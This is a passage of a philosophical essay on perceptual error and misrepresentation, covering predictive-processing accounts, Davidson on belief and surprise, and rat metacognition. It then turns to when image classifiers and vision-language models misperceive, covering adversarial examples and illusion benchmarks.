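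If the brain can't calculate *p*(*h*|*e*), it can't calculate the divergence directly either, so the word "accessible" needs qualifying. But for fixed evidence and a fixed model, the brain could calculate another quantity that rises by exactly as much as the divergence falls. By increasing this quantity, it could reduce the divergence without ever measuring it.

A small divergence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the brain's model implies an 80 per cent probability that the animal is a dog, but nine out of ten animals that look like this in this field are sheep. If the brain starts with an even guess and adjusts it to match the model, the divergence shrinks but the guess becomes less accurate.

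| | Even guess | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the brain gives to *dog* | 50% | 80% |
| Divergence from what the model implies | 0.22 | 0 |
| Divergence from the real frequencies | 0.51 | 1.36 |

The adjustment removes all the internal disagreement and takes the brain further from the truth. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this possibility. They say a divergence of zero rules out misrepresentation only relative to the model, and they define a second measure that compares the model with the actual causes in the environment. The animal couldn't calculate this second measure, though an outside observer could in principle. They expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, because the world produces the sensory signals that train the model.

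This hope is reasonable when a dog is mistaken for a sheep, since the animal may eventually bark. It is less reasonable for some illusions. In the simplified version of Weiss and colleagues' model of motion perception, an estimate of 5 degrees per second can be exactly what the model implies for a faint pattern moving at 10 degrees per second. The internal divergence is then zero, but the estimate is wrong by 5 degrees per second. Further learning needn't remove the error, because slow movements really are more common.

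Kiefer and Hohwy also argue that a system with only one hypothesis, *dog-or-sheep*, misrepresents the world to some extent, because it treats two kinds of animal with different typical sizes and faces as one kind with a single average. This is surprising, since one would expect the hypothesis to be true of any sheep. They accept that their account then leaves no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. This seems a serious drawback, because it gives up the distinction between error and omission that Millar drew with the example of the distant cloud.

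A weaker claim avoids these problems. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's work on misrepresentation, defends the principle that coherence is a guide to truth, other things being equal. It argues that cases in which coherence seems to produce false representations are only apparent counterexamples. Coherence must be a better guide when the sources could not easily share a mistake. Agreement between vision and touch to within a millimetre would be good evidence of the block's width, because few things distort both in the same way. Two visual cues could agree just as closely and both be wrong because of the same lens. Internal disagreement is therefore evidence of an error about the world, but it is not the error itself.

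### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson thought that creatures need to understand error to have any beliefs. In *Rational Animals*, he asks what makes an animal rational and takes as a criterion having "propositional attitudes", such as believing or hoping that something is so. His argument that these attitudes require the concept of belief relies on surprise.

The blog Notes from the Wired summarises Davidson's example. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, but when he checks, he finds none. He is surprised, which he would not have been without a belief about the coin. According to Davidson, the man's surprise involves an awareness of the contrast between what he believed and what he found. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. Davidson also thought that nobody could have this concept without language.

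Davidson's example of the empty pocket makes it plausible that surprise of this kind requires belief. But he also needs the converse, that anything with beliefs must be capable of such surprise, and the example doesn't show that. Hans-Johann Glock is not convinced that belief requires the concept of belief, though he thinks other arguments of Davidson's reveal limits on what animals without language can think.

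"Surprise" can also mean a reaction to something that conflicts with an expectation. Baillargeon's infants may have been surprised only in this sense when they paid renewed attention to a screen that seemed to pass through a solid object. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a dog that looks for a bone its owner has already removed. If the dog finds nothing and starts digging somewhere else, failing to find the bone has changed what it expects, but we needn't suppose that it also thinks about its earlier expectation.

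Davidson's reason for requiring language is stronger. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes on his paper, explains it with two monkeys of a species that lions hunt. In poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as though it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and this response, so it can react to the response as the wrong one. A monkey on its own would suffer for its mistake, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made one, because a creature gets the idea of being mistaken only by communicating with others.

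Vision and touch give a single perceiver something like the check a second monkey would provide, since both respond to the same block and can conflict. This is enough to detect an error, but it isn't obviously enough for the idea of a mistake, because a system can compare two estimates without treating either as false.

*Awareness of belief* raises a similar question about people. Tom thinks it isn't raining, and he is aware of both his own belief and Molly's belief that it is raining. One of these beliefs must be false. Could Tom be aware of both without being able to understand that one is false? Davidson would say no, but other philosophers disagree. If the answer is yes, even a creature that represents two conflicting beliefs may not represent an error.

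None of this affects whether a perceptual state can be wrong, because Davidson's argument is about beliefs and a nonconceptual perceptual state isn't a belief. The same teaching notes discuss male wasps that try to mate with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. They suggest that a man fooled by a similar plant could have a mistaken belief, while the wasp just acts, without any belief. Even if that is right, the wasp's visual state may still misrepresent the flower's size or position.

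### Feelings of uncertainty

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that a creature can evaluate its own perception or memory without having the concept of perception or memory. People who can't recall a name often feel that they know it, and this feeling makes them keep trying. The feeling seems to depend on cues such as how easily related information comes to mind. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), Proust holds that such feelings have nonconceptual content. They vary in degree and indicate how well a mental task is likely to go, and they can lead a creature to continue, stop or look again. If she is right, an animal could act on its uncertainty without being able to think "I may be wrong".

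Research on people suggests what an error signal in the brain might be like. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that a signal that builds up until it triggers a choice goes on to accumulate evidence that the choice was wrong. This later accumulation determines when and how accurately people report their errors. The participants knew what an error was, but a graded signal like this could presumably guide an animal that did not.

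To test whether animals use such signals, researchers let them decline a difficult task. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal played rats a burst of noise, which the rats had to classify as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, the rats could decline the test after hearing the noise and receive three pellets, which is what a guess would earn on average. They declined more often when the duration was close to the boundary between short and long. On difficult durations, they were also more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice.

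David Smith and colleagues replied in 2008 that simple associations could produce both results. Rats learn to respond "short" to very short noises and "long" to very long ones, and both tendencies weaken towards the middle. Declining always earns three pellets, so its attraction stays constant. The tendency to decline is therefore the strongest of the three for noises near the boundary, so a rat could decline there without any access to its own uncertainty.

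Accuracy can differ for the same noise because a rat's impression of its duration varies from trial to trial. Suppose that impressions of a 4.42-second noise are normally distributed around the true duration with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and the rat answers "long" whenever its impression is above 4 seconds. If it has to take every test, it will be right 70 per cent of the time. If it declines whenever its impression is between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, it will be right on 79 per cent of the tests it takes. To do this, it only has to learn that declining brings the most reward after noises that seem middling in length.

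This is a serious objection to treating the experiment as evidence of a feeling of uncertainty. Crystal and Foote later accepted that simpler mechanisms could explain results of this kind. But even if the associative explanation is right, the rat is still sensitive to error in some way. In the example, it is more likely to be wrong when its impression is near 4 seconds, and those are the impressions that lead it to decline. It therefore has a signal that varies with its own risk of error and affects what it does. Better evidence for Proust's view would come from animals that decline sensibly in a new task, before they have learned which stimuli make declining more rewarding.

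## When a vision model's misclassification is a misperception

An image classifier assigns labels such as "cat" and "dog" to pictures. A misclassification is a mismatch between its output and the label that people take as correct. It need not be a misperception, though people readily say that a model that outputs "dog" for a picture of a cat saw the cat wrongly. The model may have registered the cat accurately and still produced the wrong word. In other cases, the label that people take as correct may be wrong.

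### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the unit's activation. After training, units in early layers often respond to edges, and units in later layers often respond to parts of objects.

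The readout is the step that turns these activations into a label. For each possible label, it multiplies each activation in the last layer by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get a score. The label with the highest score becomes the output. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for an activation, or a pattern of activations, and for the property it responds to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the two apart in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, as philosophers do when they distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle might be an activation of 0.7, and its content might be that an animal's snout is fairly long.

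Suppose a simple classifier has one feature, *s*, which codes an animal's snout length as a fraction of its head length. Every dog it has to sort has a snout more than half as long as its head, and every cat has a shorter one. A sound readout gives "dog" a score of 10*s* − 5 and outputs "dog" when the score is above zero, which happens when *s* is above 0.5. The probability it assigns to "dog" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

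The classifier receives a picture of a cat whose snout length is 0.3. Here are three ways in which its output could differ from the label in the dataset:

| | Coded length | Cut-off | Output | Dataset's label | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoded snout | 0.7 | 0.5 | dog | cat | The feature value |
| Low cut-off | 0.3 | 0.2 | dog | cat | The readout |
| Wrong label | 0.3 | 0.5 | cat | dog | The dataset |

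Only the miscoded snout is a misperception, because it is the only case in which a state of the network attributes to the animal a snout length it lacks. With the low cut-off, the network codes the length correctly but misclassifies the animal on that basis. With the wrong label, the network makes no error.

Wrong labels can account for a large share of a good model's apparent errors. Suppose that a model is right about 95 per cent of pictures, that 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. If there are only two possible labels, the model and the dataset will disagree about 7.7 per cent of the pictures, and the model will be right in 37 per cent of those disagreements. If the model is instead right about 99 per cent of pictures, it will be right in 75 per cent of the disagreements.

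The miscoded snout and the low cut-off produce the same output for this picture, but an experimenter could tell them apart by setting the feature to 0.3 and running the rest of the network. The output would change to "cat" if the snout had been miscoded, but would stay "dog" if the cut-off was too low. Showing the classifier other pictures would also help, since a low cut-off should make it label every cat with a snout between 0.2 and 0.5 as a "dog".

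A misperception also needn't lead to a misclassification. If the network coded the cat's snout as 0.45, it would be wrong about the length but still output "cat". Two faults can cancel out, as when the network codes the snout too high, at 0.7, but the cut-off is also too high, at 0.8. A model's test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often its features are wrong.

Some philosophers would deny that a classifier perceives anything. They can read "misperception" here as "misrepresentation of a kind that would be misperception in an animal", but they would still have to explain what makes 0.7 the wrong value.

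### What makes the feature value wrong

The value 0.7 miscodes the snout's length only relative to some standard for which length it should correspond to. If the network always coded snouts as 0.4 longer than they are, a tracking theory would imply that 0.7 represents a length of 0.3, and the fault would lie in the readout, whose cut-off should have been 0.9.

The designer's purpose is one candidate for the standard that makes a classification wrong. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, one speaker considers a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. He says we can call this a mistake only because we have a background standard that the classifier should pick out real cats. He compares it to a false statement on Wikipedia, which misrepresents something only through the people who read it. Philosophers, however, have wanted to explain how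 a state can be wrong by the system's own standards.

Engineers decide which labels a classifier should produce, but they rarely decide which features it should use. The designer's purpose therefore explains why "dog" is the wrong output for a cat, but not why 0.7 is the wrong value for a snout feature that no one specified.

The training objective is more closely connected to the features. A classifier's loss on a training picture is typically minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the dataset's label, and training changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. But the correction for a single picture doesn't identify the faulty part. With the low cut-off, the readout's score is 10*s* − 2, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.73 and "cat" only 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. Raising the cut-off would reduce the loss, but so would coding the snout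 as shorter than 0.3, and training pushes towards both changes at once. It therefore alters a feature value that is already correct. The wrong label has a worse effect, since training then pushes the coded length up from 0.3 towards the values typical of dogs.

A better proposal appeals to the whole history of training, as teleosemantic theories appeal to the history of natural selection. One speaker in the forum dialogue suggests that an activation can have the function of indicating horses because training optimised it to occur when horses were present, even if it sometimes occurs without them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar view from Shea's theory. On this proposal, if the snout feature survived training because its values matched snout lengths, a value of 0.7 for a snout of length 0.3 is a malfunction.

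However, training rewards correct labels, not accurate estimates of snout length. If every dog in the training pictures had a long snout, a feature that indicated snout length would have reduced the loss as well as one that indicated dogs. The same problem arises over whether a frog's visual system represents flies or small dark things. Researchers have an advantage with networks, because they can train a new one on pictures that include short-snouted dogs and see whether the feature follows the snouts or the dogs. That would show what the new network's feature responds to, but not what the old one represented if its training never separated long snouts from dogs.

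How later layers use the value is a further constraint. Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories of mental content rely on information (what causes a state), use (what the state causes) or both. He describes an experiment that tested for both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. The probe could identify which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece on a certain square to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white piece there.

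The snout example shows why neither condition is enough alone. If use alone fixed content, 0.3 would represent a long snout, because the readout with the low cut-off uses it as it should use the value for a long snout. The feature would then be wrong, and the readout never could be. If information alone fixed content, and every cause counted, 0.7 would mean "a long snout, or a short one in a picture like this", and the snout would not be miscoded. This is the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren raise against researchers who infer what networks represent from correlations alone.

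The most plausible standard combines the feature's training history with how the readout uses it. The value 0.7 represents a long snout because long snouts usually produced it during training and because the readout's reliance on that correlation explains why the classifier usually succeeds. The feature's content would be more definite if the network used it for more than one purpose. For example, if another part of the network used it to estimate whether a muzzle would fit, "snout length" would explain the feature's role better than "dog".

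### The network that treats two inputs as the same

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the notion of use more exact in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask when a network implements an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure with its own variables. Roughly, it does so if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts or patterns of the network's activity so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. They call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

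Their example is a task in which someone sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are either both matched or both unmatched. The answer is "yes" for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, and also for two pairs that each contain different items. A simple algorithm compares the items within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons had the same result. Geiger and others had found that a trained network implements this algorithm. They couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units, but they could find a match after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the activity along different axes.

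Geiger and colleagues then imagine a network that fits the algorithm almost perfectly. For one pair of items that differ, the network enters the state it normally enters when two items are the same, and gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the items as the same, but another algorithm fits the network better. That algorithm has a variable that works like "same", except that it also covers this unmatched pair. If the network implements the second algorithm, it has carried out its procedure correctly.

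The snout feature can be described as "snout length" or as "snout length, except that this picture counts as 0.7". To call 0.7 an error, we have to prefer the first description, which fits the network slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons to do so. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the network moves towards the simple algorithm as an ideal. The simple algorithm might also better predict what the network will do with new inputs.

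The mapping between algorithm and network has to be restricted, because Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, every network implements every algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Geiger and colleagues accept unrestricted mapping as a minimal notion of implementation but say that not every such claim explains much. They expect an explanation to extend to untested cases, and cite evidence that some do. Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating variables inside language models helped to predict how those models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

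We can't tell from prediction alone which values are errors, however. Suppose the network represents snouts as longer than they are whenever the animal stands in snow. A description that mentions snow will then predict the network's behaviour better than "snout length" does, but the values for animals in snow are still wrong. When people adjust the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure to look equal, their settings are predictable too, but still inaccurate. We have better reason to treat the deviations as errors if they tend to be corrected, or if the values' correlation with snout length explains the network's past success.

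### Error as bad prediction

A reader who replied to the forum dialogue explains error without appealing to functions. On this view, when a cow at night triggers a state that normally occurs with horses, the state is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer equally expects the torch to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, the state may just mean "horse or cow at night". The reader adds that people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, even though this doesn't particularly matter to their evolutionary fitness.

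This proposal can't distinguish the miscoded snout from the low cut-off in a classifier that only outputs a label, since both lead to "dog". It works better if the same feature also feeds a part of the network that predicts how the animal will look in profile. A network with the miscoded snout will wrongly predict a long profile, while one with the low cut-off will correctly predict a short profile even though it also outputs "dog". So bad predictions can help locate an error when a system bases several predictions on the same feature.

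But the claim that a state is mistaken *if and only if* it leads to bad predictions is too strong. With the low cut-off, the feature value is accurate, but the readout misuses it and produces a wrong label. A prediction also has content of its own, and something has to make it about the animal's profile and not just the next set of pixels. The proposal therefore supplements an account of content but can't replace one.

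### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to change a model's output. In a well-known case from 2014, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon. At first, many researchers attributed such errors to accidents of training or to the huge number of possible pictures.

Small changes to each number in a picture can add up. Suppose a small picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a feature adds them up with weights of plus or minus 0.01. An attacker who changes each number by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range, can raise or lower the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A person would probably see no difference in the picture.

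Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks often work by changing features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function from pictures to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the usefulness of a feature *f* is the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over all pictures *x*. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. If the feature in the arithmetic above had a usefulness of 0.5, the attack could lower it to −0.46, so the feature would be useful but not robust. A snout feature with a usefulness of 0.4 would be robust if the same attack could shift it by only 0.1.

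To test whether real networks rely on useful but non-robust features, the researchers built a special training set. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then recorded "cat" as its label. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, but a new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, the researchers chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the features people could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier could only have learned to label ordinary pictures correctly from patterns that people don't notice.

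In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. Using a network they had trained to resist attacks, they altered unrelated pictures until they produced the same activations in the network's last layer as the original pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on the altered pictures was accurate and resisted attacks fairly well. When they repeated the procedure using a network without this training, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

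Eric Wallace objected that the altered pictures in the "mislabelled" set carried information from the classifier used to make them, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. Their reply seems right, and it means that some attacks exploit real patterns that predict the label.

It doesn't follow that the model perceives the altered picture correctly. Suppose an attacker alters the picture of the cat by adding a faint texture that usually occurs in pictures of dogs, and the output changes to "dog". If a feature represents only that the texture is present, its value is accurate, because the attacker put the texture there, and the mistake lies in treating the texture as a sign of a dog. If the feature represents the presence of a dog, its value is wrong. Neander and Millikan disagree in the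 same way about the frog that snaps at a pellet. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that the texture predicts dogs.

Some feature values can be wrong even when the network is responding to a real pattern. If the added texture also raises the coded snout length from 0.3 to 0.7, the network misrepresents the snout, however well the texture predicts labels in ordinary pictures. To find out whether an attack causes a misperception, researchers have to know which features it changes and what those features represent, which they can't learn from the change of label.

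Some of these patterns may be artefacts, which an instrument regularly produces when it interacts with the world, rather than properties of the scene or random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed, while someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. A non-robust feature could similarly predict labels well and yet cause errors in any later layer that processed it as a property of the animal. Such an error would be more like a perceptual illusion than a correct response to something people overlook.

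It is hard to show that a particular feature is an artefact. One suspicious kind mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one, so that an attacker can change the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that classifiers trained on the "mislabelled" pictures could not have done so well if they had learned only such mixtures. A better test is to train networks of different designs on the same pictures. A feature that appears in only one design is probably an artefact of that design.

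People can sometimes see what networks respond to. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial pictures and asked them which label a machine would choose. The participants guessed well above chance. People can tell that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it looks as if it *is* a dog, but classifiers have generally not been trained to make that distinction. Where this explains a misclassification, the network may have registered a real resemblance, and the fault would lie in having no label for a mere resemblance.

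### Features, bugs and what changed after 2019

Later researchers have doubted that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples, or that they count as features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, given that Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained on labels. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features.

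Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to separate the two kinds. They call an attack that doesn't add or remove predictive patterns an "adversarial bug", since it exploits a blind spot of one network. To find bugs, they train four more networks with the same design and training procedure but different random starting weights. They measure how much the four networks' average output changes when the attack alters the picture, and divide this by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. If the average output changes by 0.06 and ordinary pictures of cats and dogs differ by 0.75, the result is 0.08. A result near 0 suggests a bug, and a result near 1 suggests that the attack has changed something that all the networks use.

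After small changes such as cropping, flipping or slightly rotating the picture, 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial pictures still got the label the attacker wanted. Of the adversarial pictures that the researchers had designed not to fool other networks, only 3.9 per cent kept the attacker's label, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct one.

Crawford and colleagues found that weak attacks often rely on bugs, whereas stronger ones mostly change predictive patterns. They reproduced the "mislabelled" experiment, which supports the claim that non-robust features predict labels. But the attempt to remove those features was less successful. At a perturbation of 8/255, a network trained to resist attacks was right 61.6 per cent of the time, while one trained normally on the supposedly robust pictures was right only 2 per cent. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained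 in those pictures.

This makes the choice between "bugs" and "features" look false, and Crawford and colleagues think the two probably lie on a continuum. It is much harder to argue that the network is responding correctly to a real pattern in the case of bugs, since other networks with the same training don't respond to it and a slight rotation usually removes the effect. But their measure compares only outputs, so it can't show whether a bug changes a feature value or exploits the readout. All the networks also share a design, so they might share an artefact that the measure would count as a feature of the data.

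### Locating errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, and answers in words. Its errors can have more sources than a classifier's, because it may need both to recognise what is in the picture and to know something about it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four fairly small, freely downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, and removed any question that a model could answer when shown only a blank white image, which left 6,979.

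They sorted each model's answers with a series of tests:

- The model had to say "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the right thing, and "no" to three wrong suggestions. A model that guessed would pass about one time in sixteen. If it failed, they recorded an "unknown entity".
- If it passed, they checked its answer to the original question.
- If the answer was wrong, they named the thing in the question, for instance asking when Tom Cruise was born instead of when "this actor" was born. If the model now succeeded, they recorded an "unrecallable fact", and otherwise an "unknown fact".

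They also created a category of failures caused by poor visual evidence, by blurring or otherwise degrading pictures that a model had recognised until the model could no longer recognise them.

One model mistook Mukden Palace in China for the Forbidden City. Another recognised a pale tussock moth but said it came from the east coast of North America, when it is native to Asia and Europe. Errors like the second, where the model recognised the subject but didn't know the fact, were more common. Depending on the model, they accounted for 51 to 64 per cent of the questions about plants and animals, while failures to recognise the subject accounted for 6 to 26 per cent. For the other questions, the figures were about 37 per cent and 9 to 23 per cent. No model answered more than 35 per cent of either set correctly.

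Most of these errors are therefore not obviously misperceptions, because the model could recognise the thing in the picture. Errors about things it couldn't recognise are not necessarily misperceptions either. A person may see every mark on a moth's wings without knowing what the moth is called, and a model that fails the recognition test may be in the same position. Vo and colleagues note that a model may also pass the test but represent the thing too coarsely to answer the question that follows.

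They also trained probes to predict the result of each test from the model's activations before it produced an answer. The table gives averages over the four models. A perfect score is 100, and the score for random guessing depends on how common each result is.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Probability of the model's answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the thing | 86.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
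| Whether a recognition failure is due to a degraded picture | 97.0 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer is right, given recognition | 62.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the thing would correct a wrong answer | 53.5 | 47.9 | 49.8 |

The score of 97 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had degraded all the pictures in one group and none in the other, so a probe could score well just by detecting blur or noise. They warn that the score doesn't mean the problem of naturally occurring visual failures has been solved. The probes did hardly better than chance at predicting whether naming the thing would help.

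The researchers then used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified what it showed, reworded the question or supplied a relevant fact, and the original model answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. The predictions can therefore be useful, but this is weak evidence that they identify the real cause of each error, because most of the improvement generally came from supplying facts, which would help with many errors whatever their cause.

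Vo and colleagues insist that their categories are not "causal ground truth" and that an error need not have a single source. Suppose the snout classifier codes a cat's snout as 0.45 instead of 0.3, and its cut-off is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The output is "dog", but correcting either fault alone would change it to "cat". Someone who tested the feature and the readout in turn would therefore attribute the error to whichever they tested first. If the coded length were 0.7 and the cut-off 0.2, correcting either fault alone would change nothing, so each test would miss a real fault.

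Probes have a similar limitation, because they may detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Chalmers therefore prefers to combine probes with interventions like the one on the Othello network. Landau and Keren also cite a mathematical result that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and any given property. So detecting snout length with a probe in a very large network would not show that the network represents it.

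### What a high probability shows

The readout calculates the probability of "dog" from the feature value alone, so the probability is the same whether or not that value is correct. When the snout is miscoded and *s* is 0.7, the readout gives "dog" a probability of 0.88, the same as for a real dog whose snout is 0.7. People often read a model's probability as a sign of how likely its output is to be right, and a miscoded feature can make that reading wrong.

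The probability a network gives its answer can still vary with the risk of error over many pictures. If the network's coding of snouts is slightly noisy, a coded length of 0.52 is much more likely than one of 0.9 to belong to an animal on the other side of the cut-off, so the probability of the answer is close to one half. How well the probability reflects the risk depends on where the errors come from. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, when a model had recognised the thing in the picture, the probability of its answer predicted almost no better than chance whether the answer was correct.

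A classifier gains a crude form of error detection if an engineer adds a rule that it should decline to answer when its highest probability is below 0.8, like the rat that declines a test when the noise seems middling in length. Merely displaying the probability next to the answer isn't error detection, because it doesn't affect what the system does next. With the numbers used here, the rule would stop the error from the low cut-off, where "dog" gets 0.73, but not the one from the miscoded snout.

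The probes did better than the output probabilities at predicting wrong answers, so the models' activations must contain some information about upcoming errors. But the probes were not part of the models, and their success doesn't show that the models used this information. When the researchers connected the probes to a procedure that chose a remedy, the combined system could detect some errors, even if the model alone could not.

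## What vision-language models say about visual illusions

Illusions are a more controlled way to look for misperception in a model than ordinary misclassifications, because researchers know in advance which property the model might get wrong, in which direction, and what in the picture would cause the error. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, compares illusions to error messages, from which a programmer can learn more than from passed checks. If an artificial system makes the same errors as people, it may have learned to process pictures in a similar way.

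Networks without language have reproduced illusions for years. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers that were trained only to recognise objects in natural photographs but showed biases like people's when given illusions of brightness and size. Kubota and colleagues (2021) trained networks on people's judgements of illusions, and the networks sometimes showed stronger effects than people do.

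Vision-language models are harder to test because their training data also includes text about illusions, such as statements that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal but one looks longer. A model that recognises the figure can therefore give the correct answer, or the typical human answer, without comparing the lines.

Ullman tested for this with pictures he calls illusion-illusions, which resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. For example, the shafts of his Müller-Lyer arrows plainly differ in length. In December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro reported most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They even reported illusions in some of Ullman's simple control pictures. Newer models have replaced all three, but later experiments still test models on pictures that only resemble illusions.

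### Inverted figures and matched controls

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They also altered each illusion to make inverted figures, in which the correct answer was reversed. For example, the two lines in the inverted Müller-Lyer figures kept their fins but differed in length. Matched controls showed the same equal or unequal lines without the fins. The researchers asked about every picture in two opposite ways, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different, and counted a model as correct on a picture only if both answers were right.

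| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control | Illusion multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17% | 17.83% | 91.72% | 23.83% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

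GPT-5 was nearly always right about the original illusions and nearly always wrong about the inverted ones, so its average accuracy of 48 per cent does not reflect guessing. It also had some trouble with the inverted controls, so part of the problem was that the differences were hard to see. The illusion multiplier allows for this by dividing a model's change in accuracy on the illusions by its change on the controls. For GPT-5, this is 87.27 points divided by 44.31 points, or about 1.97.

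Sun and colleagues infer different causes in different model families. When the multiplier is well above 1, as for GPT-5, they think a remembered answer overrides what the model sees. They attribute a value near 1, like Claude Opus 4.1's, to competition between memory and perception. They take values below 1, which they found for all the Qwen models, as a sign that the model's vision is weak to begin with.

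They also varied how strongly they altered the figures. GPT-5's accuracy on inverted illusions stayed between 0 and 5 per cent at every strength, while Claude Opus 4.1's ranged from about 22 to 40 per cent. In another test, they showed the models only the fins and asked whether the two lines were equal. Every time, GPT-5 answered as if the lines were there and equal. This is strong evidence of recall, since the picture contained no lines to compare.

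The other diagnoses are less certain. Fins and similar additions lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy by about 21 points on the original figures and 22 on the inverted ones, as we would expect if the additions made every comparison harder. A multiplier can also be low because a model does badly on the original illusions and has little accuracy to lose, as with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. That model also gave the same answer to opposite questions 47 per cent of the time, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the questions.

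Results also vary widely within a family. Qwen3-VL-235B judged 99 per cent of the inverted Müller-Lyer figures correctly, but only 32 per cent of the same lines without fins. It was wrong about every inverted Ebbinghaus figure.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore what they knew and rely only on direct visual perception. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98 to 65.95 per cent on inverted illusions of size but fell from 98.35 to 14.05 per cent on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 could see the differences all along and that the instruction switched it from recalling to looking. I doubt this follows. A model that began to answer "different" whenever a figure had fins or surrounding circles would also do better on the inverted figures and worse on the originals, even if it detected no difference.

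GPT-5 still answered every question about the original controls correctly under the same instruction, so it had no general tendency to call equal things different. It made that mistake only when the picture contained elements that could cause an illusion. Those elements may have distorted its estimates of size, or it may have taken "direct visual perception" as a request to describe how the figure looks to people. The questions didn't ask which of the two things was larger, so we can't tell from the scores whether its errors went in the direction of the illusion.

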